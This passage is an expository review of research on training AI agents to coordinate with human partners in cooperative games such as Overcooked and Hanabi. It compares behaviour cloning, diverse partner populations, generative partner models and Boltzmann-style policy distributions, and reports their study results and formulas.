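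*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines the problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must use a limited supply of hints to play the cards in order. The maximum score is 25, and a third mistake reduces the score to zero. The paper's clone, trained on 235,000 two-player games, predicted about 64% of human moves and averaged 19.72 points when paired with itself.

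An agent trained as a best response to this clone averaged 23.19 with it. Hu and colleagues think the agent may have been exploiting the clone's faults, because the score is so high for such a weak partner. The agent averaged only 16.73 with 56 people of mixed ability, but human experts averaged 14.54 with the same people. The standard errors are about 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the agent's lead is uncertain, but a best response to a flawed clone still performed about as well as experienced players.

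Their remedy keeps both the human model and the agent close to recorded play. To build better human models, they combine the clone with a search that estimates the value Q(a) of each action:

P(a) ∝ c(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

A large λ keeps the model close to the clone, while a small one gives more weight to winning. Varying λ produced models of different skill levels, which averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points when paired with themselves. The researchers then trained an agent to play with these models, adding a small bonus for actions the original clone considered likely. When two actions are almost equally good, the agent picks the more human one, which keeps it closer to situations the recordings cover. During real games, it also looks ahead to avoid severe mistakes.

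With the 56 mixed players, this agent averaged 17.18, not significantly better than the plain best response. In 224 games with experts, it averaged 22.23, compared with 21.21 for the plain best response (p = .097), and 32% of its games were perfect, compared with 23% (p = .058). The remedy probably helps with strong players, but exploiting the clone does not seem to have lowered the plain best response's scores much here.

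More data doesn't necessarily make a clone robust. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained clones on 46,525 three-player Hanabi games, but the clones scored zero in 71% of games with copies of themselves. After further training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone, the models scored zero in only 0.27% of games. The further training made them somewhat worse at predicting people, and accuracy in one of the three-player models fell by 8 percentage points to 43%.

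Dizdarević and colleagues used the repaired models as human proxies. In the two-player game, an agent trained with a plain clone of the full dataset averaged 22.59 with the proxies, almost as high as the 22.76 they averaged with themselves. So a clone can be a useful training partner without being robust. But this was an easy test, because the clone and the proxies were built from the same recordings. The score also dropped to 19.41 when the agent trained with a clone of only 1,858 games.

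Carroll and colleagues proposed a more direct solution, repeated data collection, but did not try it. The designer trains an agent with the clone, records people playing with that agent, retrains the clone on the new games and then trains the agent again. If people ignore the plates the agent leaves on the odd counter, the next clone will too, and the agent will no longer gain anything by leaving them there. However, every round requires new participants, and each new agent may find a different fault in the clone to exploit.

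The agent can also meet situations that it never saw while training with the clone. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents released from the 2019 study, including the clone-trained one, and found that leaving plates on several counters in Cramped Room stopped the agents from making progress. Some stood in a corner, while others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

### A partner that never learns

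In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving area after picking up a soup, even if a person was blocking it. People noticed this and stayed out of the way, while the human proxy kept running into the agent.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. The clone used in training had no memory of earlier moves either, so the agent had no chance to learn that a partner can adapt. An unusual but efficient routine might be worth sticking to if the person will pick it up within a minute, but with a fixed clone the routine never starts to help.

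The objection applies to the 2019 clone more than to cloning in general. The Hanabi clones of Dizdarević and colleagues use a network with a memory of the game so far. Its weights stay fixed during play, but an unexpected hint from the partner changes its later forecasts. Such a clone can still only reproduce adaptation that occurred in its recordings. If the recordings show people playing with people, they contain no examples of someone getting used to an AI's habits, though repeated data collection would supply some.

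### Copying several styles of play

A single clone can also mix different people's habits. Suppose half the cooks in Coordination Ring always walk clockwise and the other half always walk anticlockwise. When the current situation doesn't show which habit the cook has, the clone assigns each direction a probability of one half. If a game has five such moments, the clone picks the same direction every time in only one game out of 16, although every real cook does so in every game. An agent trained with this clone has no reason to learn from its partner's earlier choices, because they don't help predict the next one.

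Newer imitation models add a variable m that represents the style or intention behind the behaviour. The probability of an action then becomes

p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) p(m | s) dm.

The model may match the old clone when averaged over all styles, but while m stays the same, it behaves like one particular kind of person.

In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) use written descriptions to define m. They give a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, short animations of recorded behaviour in batches of eight, and ask it for phrases that distinguish the animations from one another. A second model turns the phrases into vectors. The researchers then train a generator to produce a suitable vector from recent images, and a policy to choose actions based on the situation and the vector. During play, the generator updates the vector at fixed intervals,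 so the person's recent behaviour can influence the forecast. A designer can also start the model with a written description of the desired style.

Over 100 Overcooked games with a human proxy, this model averaged 151.8 points in Cramped Room, against 115.8 for a clone with the same kind of policy network but no descriptions. In Asymmetric Advantages, it averaged 227.6 against the clone's 215.8. In a robot task that involved aligning a box, one version raised the success rate from 66% to 80% but behaved less variedly than the plain clone. Another version reached 72% with more variety.

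It is less clear that the descriptions themselves account for the improvement. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced them with random vectors in the box task, the model did worse than with descriptions but still better than the plain clone. The Overcooked scores come from games with a proxy rather than people. The imitation model was itself the partner in these games, so the scores don't show whether it would be a better training partner for another agent.

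A model of several styles should also cope with a person whose style is new to it. *Moving Out* (2025) tests this in a task where two partners move continuously instead of from square to square. The researchers recorded people collaborating in different ways on the same 12 maps. They divide the recordings into two groups by participant, train a separate agent on each group and have the agents play together, so that each agent's partner is modelled on people who were not in its training data.

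Modelling more styles leaves fewer recordings for each. If the 16 games from one kitchen contained four distinct styles, each style would have about four games, and fewer if some were set aside for a proxy. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* reports that a partner simulator trained only on limited human data easily drifts into unfamiliar situations and becomes brittle. The paper instead proposes learning a wide range of styles mostly from artificial partners, then using the human recordings to concentrate training on the styles closest to human play. In its experiments, this worked better than a simulator trained on the human data alone.

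## The case for training with many artificial partners

An agent that trains with one model of a person depends on that model being right. Strouse and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need an accurate model of people if its practice partners differ enough in habits and skill. A new human partner is then another variation on the partners it trained with, and researchers don't have to collect data on people or specify how they err.

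The designer builds a population of M partner policies, h₁ to h_M, and searches for the agent policy π with the highest average score:

(1/M) × Σ J(π, hᵢ).

The population still contains assumptions about people, but they cover a range of possible partners. An agent with memory can narrow that range during a game. If each partner always walks the same way round the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the agent can watch the first move and then go the same way. More generally, the best policy acts as if it gave each partner in the population a weight of

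P(hᵢ | history) ∝ hᵢ(a₁ | s₁) × hᵢ(a₂ | s₂) × …

Past behaviour therefore changes what the agent does, which a Boltzmann model with a fixed reward and β doesn't allow. But the agent has to learn this rule, or an equivalent one, through reinforcement learning, and it may learn a worse one.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues wanted their population to cover differences in people's skill and in how they resolve symmetrical choices, such as whether to pass someone on the left or the right. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts by training 32 self-play agents that differ only in the random starting values of their networks. Because the agents train separately, they can arrive at different conventions.

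During training, the program saves copies of each agent, called checkpoints. It keeps the untrained network, the finished agent, and the copy whose score was closest to half the finished agent's. Training 32 agents therefore yields 96 partners of varying skill.

In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from these 96. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent must do all the adapting. Strouse and colleagues contrast this with population play, in which 32 agents train with one another and tend to end up playing alike.

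The weak partners were essential. With a human proxy, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game across the five kitchens, but only 4.7 if it had trained with only fully trained partners. When it played with untrained partners, the same change cut its score from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the partners' network designs recovered only part of the loss. The number of partners mattered less. The score with the proxy rose from 8.4 with four self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, and to only 10.8 with 128.

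One probable reason is that people playing the game rarely move. An agent that has practised only with skilled, constantly moving partners has little experience of someone standing in its way.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens, and earned 10 cents for every dish served. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred.

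Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a clone (p < .001 for each comparison). The analysis allowed for differences between participants, so these p-values are more trustworthy than those of the 2019 study. People also preferred the agent to the clone-trained one, but this result barely reached significance (p = .047). In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

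The clone-trained agent still beat self-play, as in 2019. But its comparison with Fictitious Co-Play may have been unfair, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in 2019, and split them between the training clone and the proxy. However, they report that their clones performed about as well as the earlier ones.

### Making partners differ on purpose

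Separately trained agents may still happen to learn the same habits. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) therefore adds a reward for variety. If π̄(a | s) is the average probability that the partners give to action a in situation s, the population entropy in that situation is

−Σ π̄(a | s) ln π̄(a | s).

Two partners that always walk clockwise have zero entropy when they choose a direction. If one of them switches to anticlockwise, the entropy rises to ln 2, or 0.69. Each partner therefore gains by taking actions that are rare in the population, as long as those actions don't lose too many points. A second stage trains the agent with the finished population.

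However, two partners that each choose a direction at random also have an entropy of 0.69. The measure can't distinguish partners with different fixed habits from partners with no habits, although only the first kind gives an agent a reason to remember what its partner did. The paper derives population entropy as a lower bound on a fuller measure, which counts differences between pairs of partners separately but takes more computation.

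Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, identify a different gap. All these partners learn to maximise the game's score, whereas people may care about other things. Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some partners a private reward:

R_w = w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + …

The events include picking up an onion and serving a soup, and the weights w are random. For each set of weights, two agents train together, one to maximise the hidden reward and the other the game's score. The first agent then joins the population as a biased partner.

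Different weights often produce the same behaviour, so Yu and colleagues count how often each partner triggers each event and keep the partners whose counts differ most. When they skipped this step, the population had 54 partners instead of 36, but the agent scored lower in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Half of the final population are biased partners, and the rest are maximum-entropy partners that play for the real score.

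### A cook who avoids onions

Suppose a kitchen has onions near the pot and tomatoes further away. A game is long enough to make ten onion soups or eight tomato soups, and each soup earns 20 points. A cook who tries to maximize points makes onion soup and scores 200.

If the cook instead has a hidden reward of 20 for each soup served and −3 for each onion picked up, an onion soup is worth only 11 to this cook, because it takes three onions. Ten onion soups are then worth 110, while eight tomato soups are worth 160. The cook therefore makes only tomato soup and scores 160 in every game, 40 fewer than it would with onion soup.

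Any penalty above 1.33 per onion has the same effect, which is why random weights produce so many duplicates. A Boltzmann model based on the real score would give onion soup at least as high a probability as tomato soup, no matter how many tomatoes the cook had already fetched.

Yu and colleagues built a kitchen like this, called Distant Tomato. Every partner in their Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make only onion soup, and so did the agent that trained with them. When its partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and spoiled it. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, this agent averaged 16 points, while the one trained with hidden preferences averaged 278. The gap was much smaller, 178 to 235, when the scripted partner spent half its time trying to deliver soups.

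The hidden preference only generates the partner's behaviour, and the AI still trains to maximise the real score. The AI therefore learns to help with tomato soup whether the person dislikes onions or wrongly believes that tomatoes are worth more. But it doesn't learn when it would be better to point out the mistake.

Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed policy, there is a hidden reward under which that policy is part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. A cook whose reward is always zero has no reason to change policy. The theorem doesn't show that random event weights will produce the errors people make. For example, no weight on picking up or serving things gives a cook a reason to always take the long way round a counter.

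The method helped in games with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. In a free-play stage, they clearly preferred its agent to those trained with three other population methods. When Yu and colleagues then asked them to score as high as possible, the four agents did about equally well in two simple kitchens. In Many Orders, which has three pots, teams with the hidden-preference agent averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In Distant Tomato, only the hidden-preference agent ever added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot, doing so 1.4 times per game on average. It also scored about as well as the others when the person preferred onions. These figures are rough because each kitchen had only about a dozen people.

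### Sampling partners from a generative model

Even a large population contains a limited number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* fills the gaps between them with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples into short codes and reconstruct them. The network trains on 100,000 games between members of a population. An encoder turns one player's game into a code z of 16 numbers, and a decoder predicts the player's next action from z and what the player has done so far. Training rewards accurate predictions and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

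For each practice game, the program draws a random code z, and the decoder uses it to play as a partner. Some codes lie between those of existing partners and produce a mixture of their styles.

A few recorded human games can show which codes matter most. The researchers encode the recordings, average the codes and sample new partners from around that average. They also adjust the model to fit the recordings.

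In a comparison of nine agents, 80 people played one-minute rounds in random order. They played in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a variant with added tomatoes called Multi-strategy Counter. The table shows average team scores for seven of the agents.

| The agent's training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | No | 26 | 34 |
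| Generative model of that population | No | 58 | 65 |
| Maximum-entropy population | No | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of that population | No | 81 | 88 |
| A single clone | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human games only | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| Generative model of the maximum-entropy population, centred on human games | Yes | 91 | 93 |

The clone-trained agent scored at least twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. This Fictitious Co-Play population came from eight self-play agents instead of 32. But in experiments by Strouse and colleagues, an agent trained with a population from eight averaged 9.1 deliveries with the proxy, compared with 10.6 for 32, so population size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The 2024 study also used only complex kitchens and had more human recordings to train the clone.

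Neither study settles whether training with a population of partners is generally better than training with a clone. The maximum-entropy agent beat the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit but lost to it in Multi-strategy Counter, so the answer depends on the kitchen and on how the designer builds the population.

The combined method in the last row had the highest average in both kitchens, but its lead over the clone-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter was not significant (p = .43). The paper's text reports leads of 60% and 43% over the most competitive baselines, while its table of scores implies about 20% and 9%. Replacing the maximum-entropy population with a generative model of it helped significantly only in Multi-strategy Counter.

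### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

All of these methods train an agent for a particular kitchen or a small set of them. Jha and colleagues vary the environment instead of the partner, by training an agent to play with itself in randomly generated kitchens. Their method maximises the average of J(π, π; m) over these kitchens m.

Varying the layout during training might help an agent coordinate with new partners, as a small game illustrates. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score by standing on different green squares. If the layout is always the same, agents trained by self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down". A separately trained agent may have learned the opposite rule, and both then head for the same square. If the squares and starting positions change every game, no fixed rule of this kind works, so the agent has to respond to where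 its partner is.

The agent trained on many layouts scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in a layout it had never seen, where a perfect responder would score 0.955. Fictitious Co-Play adapted to new partners better than self-play in the layout it had trained on, but failed when the squares moved. Jha and colleagues report that in Overcooked games with people, the agent trained across kitchens outscored population-based training and received higher cooperation ratings from participants than every other method.

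Changing the layout during training doesn't always prevent private conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained this way in a foraging game where both players must stand on the same goal. The agents handled new goal locations well with a familiar partner, but with a new partner they scored about half as much as agents trained with the researchers' own method.

Cross-Environment Co-Play trains a population of self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late checkpoints. It then trains a new agent with this population, again in generated kitchens. Jha and colleagues had also tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a second training task, predicting the next state of the game, and found that agents coordinated clearly worse without it.

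In the study, 73 people played 200-step games with six agents in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The researchers' agent achieved the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of its five rivals had trained separately in each one. This is strong evidence that varying both partners and kitchens works better than varying either alone. The study doesn't show whether human recordings would add anything, because it included no clone-trained agent.

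### Blocked states and slow reactions

Two other methods from 2026 create imperfect partners without inventing preferences. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise partners for entering certain situations. If B is a set of blocked states, the partner's reward becomes

R − α if the next state is in B, and R otherwise,

where α is the size of the penalty. In practice, the penalty also grows as the partner gets closer to a blocked state. A cook who has to avoid one spot by a counter may learn a longer route and then take it in every game. This cook is competent but makes a consistent error.

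Blocking the wrong state can make a partner useless. A cook who can't pick up plates will never serve a soup. For each state, Kang and colleagues estimate the loss of value ΔV from blocking it, then choose which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−kΔV). They raise k from 0 to 1 during training, so early partners have handicaps of any severity and later ones mostly have mild ones.

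In a game where four agents must spread out over four squares, they can do so in 24 ways. Agents trained with this method scored 982 with copies of themselves and 957 with separately trained agents, while the scores of Fictitious Co-Play agents dropped from 987 to 236. Kang and colleagues also report strong coordination with people. Their method took 30 million training steps, compared with 3 billion for training across kitchens.

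*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) objects that half-trained networks make mistakes for reasons that have little to do with people, and that hidden rewards reflect the designer's biases. Its partners pursue the same goal as everyone else but have human physical limits. The task is to land a spacecraft, with the AI controlling the main engine and its partner the side thrusters.

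Each partner sees the situation 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and its commands take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to reach the controls. After acting, it needs 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can act again. It also misses changes in speed and tilt that fall below thresholds taken from studies of human perception. The delays vary from moment to moment, but each partner has its own average delays and its own sensitivity. A slow partner will therefore tend to correct tilts too late, even though it has no unusual preferences.

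Simmons and colleagues report preliminary evidence that these partners play more like people than unconstrained agents do. Agents trained with 45 of them matched the best alternatives when playing with unfamiliar artificial partners, but haven't been studied with human teammates yet. The approach may also matter less in Overcooked, because the combined delay would be about one step of 150 to 200 milliseconds, and slow reactions don't explain why someone uses the wrong pot for an entire game.

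### An agent without a forecast

An agent trained with a population outputs its own next action, not a probability for each action the person might take. Without those probabilities, a designer can't score its predictions of the person with cross-entropy or check them before it acts. A separate planner also can't use the agent as a human model, the way the autonomous car in the earlier driving experiments used its model of the driver.

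Supporters can reply that the goal is good teamwork, which the studies with people measure directly. An agent that steps aside at the right moment has in some sense anticipated its partner, even if it doesn't output a probability for what the partner will do. This is a reasonable answer for a cooking game, but it is less satisfactory where a wrong expectation could injure someone and the designer wants to find the error beforehand.

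Researchers can also add a forecast. Zhang and colleagues train their agent to minimise

−ln p(next state | history, the agent's own action).

The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the network can predict that state well only if it keeps track of the partner. The researchers could use the trained agent's internal state to predict an artificial partner's next movement far more accurately than chance, and to infer the partner's skill level.

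*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explicitly forecasts its partner's position and actions in games where the partner is often out of sight. One part of the agent estimates where the partner is and where it will be at several later moments. Another predicts what the partner will do, with separate estimates for its immediate reaction and its longer-term tendencies. The agent uses these estimates to choose its own actions. With 12 unfamiliar artificial partners, it averaged 249 points in an open kitchen, compared with 166 for the next-best method. In a kitchen that forced the players to cooperate, it led by only 25 points to 24. Yang and colleagues report that a study with people also supports the method.

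These additions answer the objection that there is no forecast, but they don't guarantee an accurate one, because the networks learn what artificial partners do. If no partner in the population ever makes tomato soup, the forecast can be confident and wrong when a person picks up a tomato, and only a test against human behaviour can reveal the error.

### Too narrow or too broad

The onion-only population is clearly too narrow, and *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* describes another that is. The CoMeDi method rewards partners for having incompatible conventions but avoids pairs that sabotage the game. In Multi-strategy Counter, an onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin each other's soups, so the population had no tomato cooks. The generative model trained on this population never used tomatoes either, and its agent averaged only 35 points with people. Although a generative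 model can fill in the space between known styles, it can't be relied on to produce a style missing from its training population.

Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games might require an unrealistically large population of partners. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They argue that a single agent trained with a large, varied population tends to become a static generalist, which finds one way of playing that works tolerably with everyone and stops adapting.

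They demonstrate this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob either guesses the number, scoring +1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes for 0, and then learns the answer. Different Alices use different codes. If all the one-to-one codes are equally common, a Bob who ignores past rounds loses half a point per guess on average, so he should always pass and score 0. A Bob who remembers them can pass the first time he sees each of three letters, work out the fourth by elimination, and score at least 13. In the experiment, a single agent kept up with the researchers' method when the population was small, but fell behind as the population grew.

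The same thing can happen in the cooperative tree from the start of this report if the safe branch is worth 6. The AI should then rely on its partner only if the partner errs less than two times in seven. If a third of the training population always errs and the rest never do, an agent that doesn't adapt will take the safe branch with everyone and earn 6. The partners that always err make it too cautious with a person who errs one time in ten, since relying on that person would earn 7.3 on average.

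Ni and colleagues respond by grouping partners and training a specialist as the best response to each group. They group partners by how well the partners play together, which they measure by dividing the score two pairs achieve after swapping members by the score they achieve before the swap. During a game, another network infers the person's intentions, such as fetching an onion, and selects the specialist for the most similar group. In Overcooked tests with artificial partners, this method beat a single best response, and the gap widened as the population grew. But a person who fits none of the groups may get the wrong specialist.

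The other remedy is to choose the partners more carefully, which requires some knowledge of people. Yu and colleagues rely on a designer's list of events people might care about, Simmons and colleagues rely on measured reaction times, and the generative method can use recorded games. With a maximum-entropy population, centring the model on a small set of human recordings was associated with a rise from 81 to 91 points in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in Multi-strategy Counter, although the researchers did not report a significance test.

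## The case for combining assumed goals with observed behaviour

The designer of an AI partner often knows both what the task rewards and what the human partner has done so far. The argument for combining the two is that the reward helps to predict what someone will do in a situation that nobody has recorded, while observed behaviour reveals errors that the reward can't explain.

Researchers have combined assumed goals with observed behaviour in two ways. One method starts from an assumed reward and learns about the person during the task, while the other starts from recordings of people's behaviour and adds planning.

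### A distribution over habits

The Boltzmann model can't learn the walker's habit of taking route A instead of the shorter route B, because it contains only one policy. Laidlaw and Dragan propose an alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, which applies the exponential formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ μ(π) × exp(β J(π)).

J(π) is the expected total reward for a person following policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The factor μ(π) is a starting weight that doesn't depend on the reward. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but each policy fixes how the person behaves in every situation, including any mistakes they repeat.

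This distribution is a prior, the model's estimate before it has seen the person do anything. Each action then updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

To forecast the next action, the model averages the predictions of all the policies, weighted by these updated probabilities:

P(a_t | history, s_t) = ∫ π(a_t | s_t) P(π | history) dπ.

A two-policy example shows the effect. Suppose the walker habitually takes either A or B, but departs from that habit on 10% of mornings. The prior is 0.88 for the B habit and 0.12 for the A habit. If the walker takes A on the first morning, the A habit has weight 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108 and the B habit 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.088. The probability of the A habit rises from 0.12 to 0.108/0.196, or about 0.55.

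| Mornings on route A so far | Probability that A is the habit | Forecast that the walker takes A next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Each morning that the person takes route A multiplies the odds that they have a habit of taking it by nine. After two such mornings, the model predicts that the person will make a mistake, which the ordinary Boltzmann model never predicts.

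The result depends heavily on the prior, which can favour B much more strongly than 0.88 to 0.12. J(π) adds up a habit's value over time. With values of 10 for B and 8 for A, and 10% lapses either way, the A habit loses an average of 1.6 a day relative to the B habit. If each morning counts for 10% less than the one before, the total loss is 16. At β = 1, the prior odds against the A habit are then e¹⁶ to 1, or nearly nine million to one, and the walker must take A eight mornings in a row before it becomes the more likely habit. A prior of 0.88 for B requires a β of about 0.125. The method therefore learns a habit more slowly the more value the habit loses, and β determines how much more slowly.

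### How the model represents consistency

The starting weight μ describes how consistent people are before the reward is taken into account. For each situation, Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. When its parameter α is small, most policies put nearly all their probability on one action, and different policies favour different actions. Nearly every policy is close to random when α is large.

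An example without the reward shows what α does. If a cook has six possible actions and has taken the same one all n times a situation came up, the model gives that action a probability of (n + α)/(n + 6α) the next time.

| α | Before any observation | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Laidlaw and Dragan used 0.2 for most of their experiments. They also tried 1, which made the forecasts of real players worse in all three kitchens they studied.

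The table covers a single situation, but the model can also use behaviour in one situation to predict behaviour in another. The draws from μ are independent, so the link between situations has to come from the reward. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a cook who turned clockwise at one corner and anticlockwise at the next would walk back and forth and never deliver a soup. Such a policy has a low J(π), so it is improbable. Most of the probable policies go the same way at both corners, so a cook who turns clockwise at the first will probably do so at the second.

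The reward doesn't connect every pair of similar situations. Suppose a cook always puts spare plates on the left-hand counter in one part of the kitchen, though the choice of counter doesn't affect the score. The exact formula gives no reason to expect the same preference in other parts of the kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan justify their model partly by psychological research showing that people act similarly in similar situations, but the formula includes only part of that regularity.

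### Training a network to produce policies

Even a small kitchen has an enormous number of situations, and a policy needs a set of action probabilities for each one. A program can't list all the policies and weigh them as in the two-habit example. Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a neural network f that takes two inputs, the situation s and a list of random numbers z:

π(a | s) = f(s, z)ₐ.

The program draws z from a standard normal distribution and keeps it fixed for a whole game, so each z gives its own complete policy. In a small grid world where a person carries apples from a tree to a basket around an obstacle, z needs only two numbers. After training, one number controlled which way the person walked to the tree, and the other controlled which way they walked back. For Overcooked, z contains 1,000 numbers.

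The network has to produce policies in the proportions that the formula requires. Let q be the distribution of policies it currently produces. Training minimises the KL divergence from q to the target distribution. This is a measure of how much two distributions differ, equal to the average of ln(q/P) over policies drawn from q. Substituting the formula for P and dropping a constant turns this into maximising

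E[β J(π)] − KL(q ‖ μ),

where E is the average over policies drawn from q. The first term rewards policies that do well at the task. The second penalises the network for moving away from the starting distribution μ, which keeps it from producing one excellent policy every time. Laidlaw and Dragan describe the second term as entropy, because it keeps the policies varied.

A reinforcement learning algorithm can handle the first term, but nobody can calculate the second directly, because that would require the probability of each policy the network might produce. They estimate it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the first network's policies from policies drawn from μ. It gives each policy a score d(π), high if the policy looks like the network's work and low if it looks like a draw from μ. A perfectly trained discriminator's score is

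d(π) = ln(q(π)/μ(π)),

and its average over the network's policies is exactly the divergence. The final objective is therefore to maximise the average of β J(π) − d(π).

This objective leads back to the original formula. If the network produces a policy twice as often as μ does, the policy's penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 10, the value Laidlaw and Dragan used, an extra 0.069 of expected reward offsets this penalty. Training settles when every policy has the same balance of reward and penalty, which happens when q(π) is proportional to μ(π) exp(β J(π)).

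In practice the match is only approximate. The discriminator receives ten situations and the action taken in each, because with more it could distinguish the network's policies too easily and training became unstable. It could miss patterns that appear only over longer stretches of play. Laidlaw and Dragan also report that the method is prone to the same instability as generative adversarial networks, image generators that train against a discriminator in the same way.

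### From sampled policies to a forecast

Once the network is trained, predicting a person means working out which values of z fit their behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan tried doing this directly, with a program that describes each of the 1,000 numbers in z by a mean and a spread and adjusts these after every observed action. But the method is slow, and it treats the numbers as independent and gives each a single peak. If a cook's first moves fit two very different styles, the program can't represent both as separate possibilities.

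Their second method, which does not use z, trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on games played by 50,000 sampled policies, one game each. The transformer learns to predict a player's next action from the current situation and everything the player has done so far. The forecast with the lowest average cross-entropy on these games is the weighted average over policies given above, so a network that predicts the actions well approximates Bayes' rule without calculating a weight for each policy.

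The transformer learns from 50,000 artificial players how much one action reveals about the next, then applies this to a real person within a game of about three minutes. The model predicted recorded human players nearly as well as a clone did.

The approach resembles training with a population of partners, and Laidlaw and Dragan call their distribution essentially an infinite population. Unlike training with a population, it uses the formula to determine how common each kind of partner is, and it produces an explicit forecast.

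### What the policy distribution assumes

The designer must know the reward, which in Overcooked comes from the rules. Where the rules don't supply it, Laidlaw and Dragan suggest learning a simple reward function from a small amount of data in other environments. They also hope that a better model of human error will help machines infer what people want, but leave that to future work. Such a model could help with the walker, because it can attribute the detour to habit instead of a fondness for route A. But if the reward is also uncertain, habit and a bakery on the route explain the same walks equally well, and which explanation the model favours depends on its priors.

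The formula also assumes that people are close to optimal. It gives very poor policies almost no prior probability, so it may nearly rule out the behaviour of a beginner who has misunderstood the game. The paper accepts this limit and argues from its results that people played Overcooked well enough for the model to be useful.

A less obvious assumption is that the person's policy stays the same. Suppose the walker takes A for four mornings, and then a colleague points out that B is shorter. After three mornings on B, the two-habit model still gives the A habit a probability of 0.55, because only the difference between the two counts matters. B becomes the more likely habit again only after a fourth morning. The longer someone has had a habit, the longer the model takes to detect that they have dropped it.

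In Overcooked, one z controls both cooks during training, so J(π) is the reward that a policy earns with a copy of itself, as in self-play. A routine that works well only when both cooks follow it therefore counts as nearly optimal, even if it would do badly with a stranger. The distribution includes many such routines, so it should work better than a single self-play agent, but it doesn't model someone adjusting to an unfamiliar partner.

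### Planning that stays close to a clone

The other combined method begins with recorded behaviour. Its developers wanted to fix a weakness of clones, which often play worse than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Maia, a set of chess programs that each copy players of a particular rating. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below that level except in the fastest games, where people have little time to think. Strong players look several moves ahead, and a clone that only maps positions to moves has trouble reproducing the choices they reach that way.

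A search program does look ahead, but left to itself it chooses moves that people would not. Jacob and colleagues therefore let it plan while charging it for departing from the clone. If c(a) is the clone's probability for action a and Q(a) is the action's estimated value, the model chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) Q(a) − λ Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/c(a)).

The second sum is the KL divergence from p to the clone, and λ is the price of moving away from it. The solution is

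p(a) ∝ c(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

the formula that Hu and colleagues used to build their human models for Hanabi. The general method is known as piKL.

If the clone gives every action the same probability, c(a) drops out and the formula becomes the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. Noisy rationality is therefore the special case in which the designer has learned nothing from recordings about which actions are more likely.

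Suppose 70% of recorded walkers take the longer route A, so a clone gives B a probability of 0.30. The values are again 8 for A and 10 for B. The combined model gives B a probability of 0.34 at λ = 10, 0.54 at λ = 2 and 0.76 at λ = 1. As long as λ is above about 2.4, the combined model still gives the mistaken choice, A, the higher probability.

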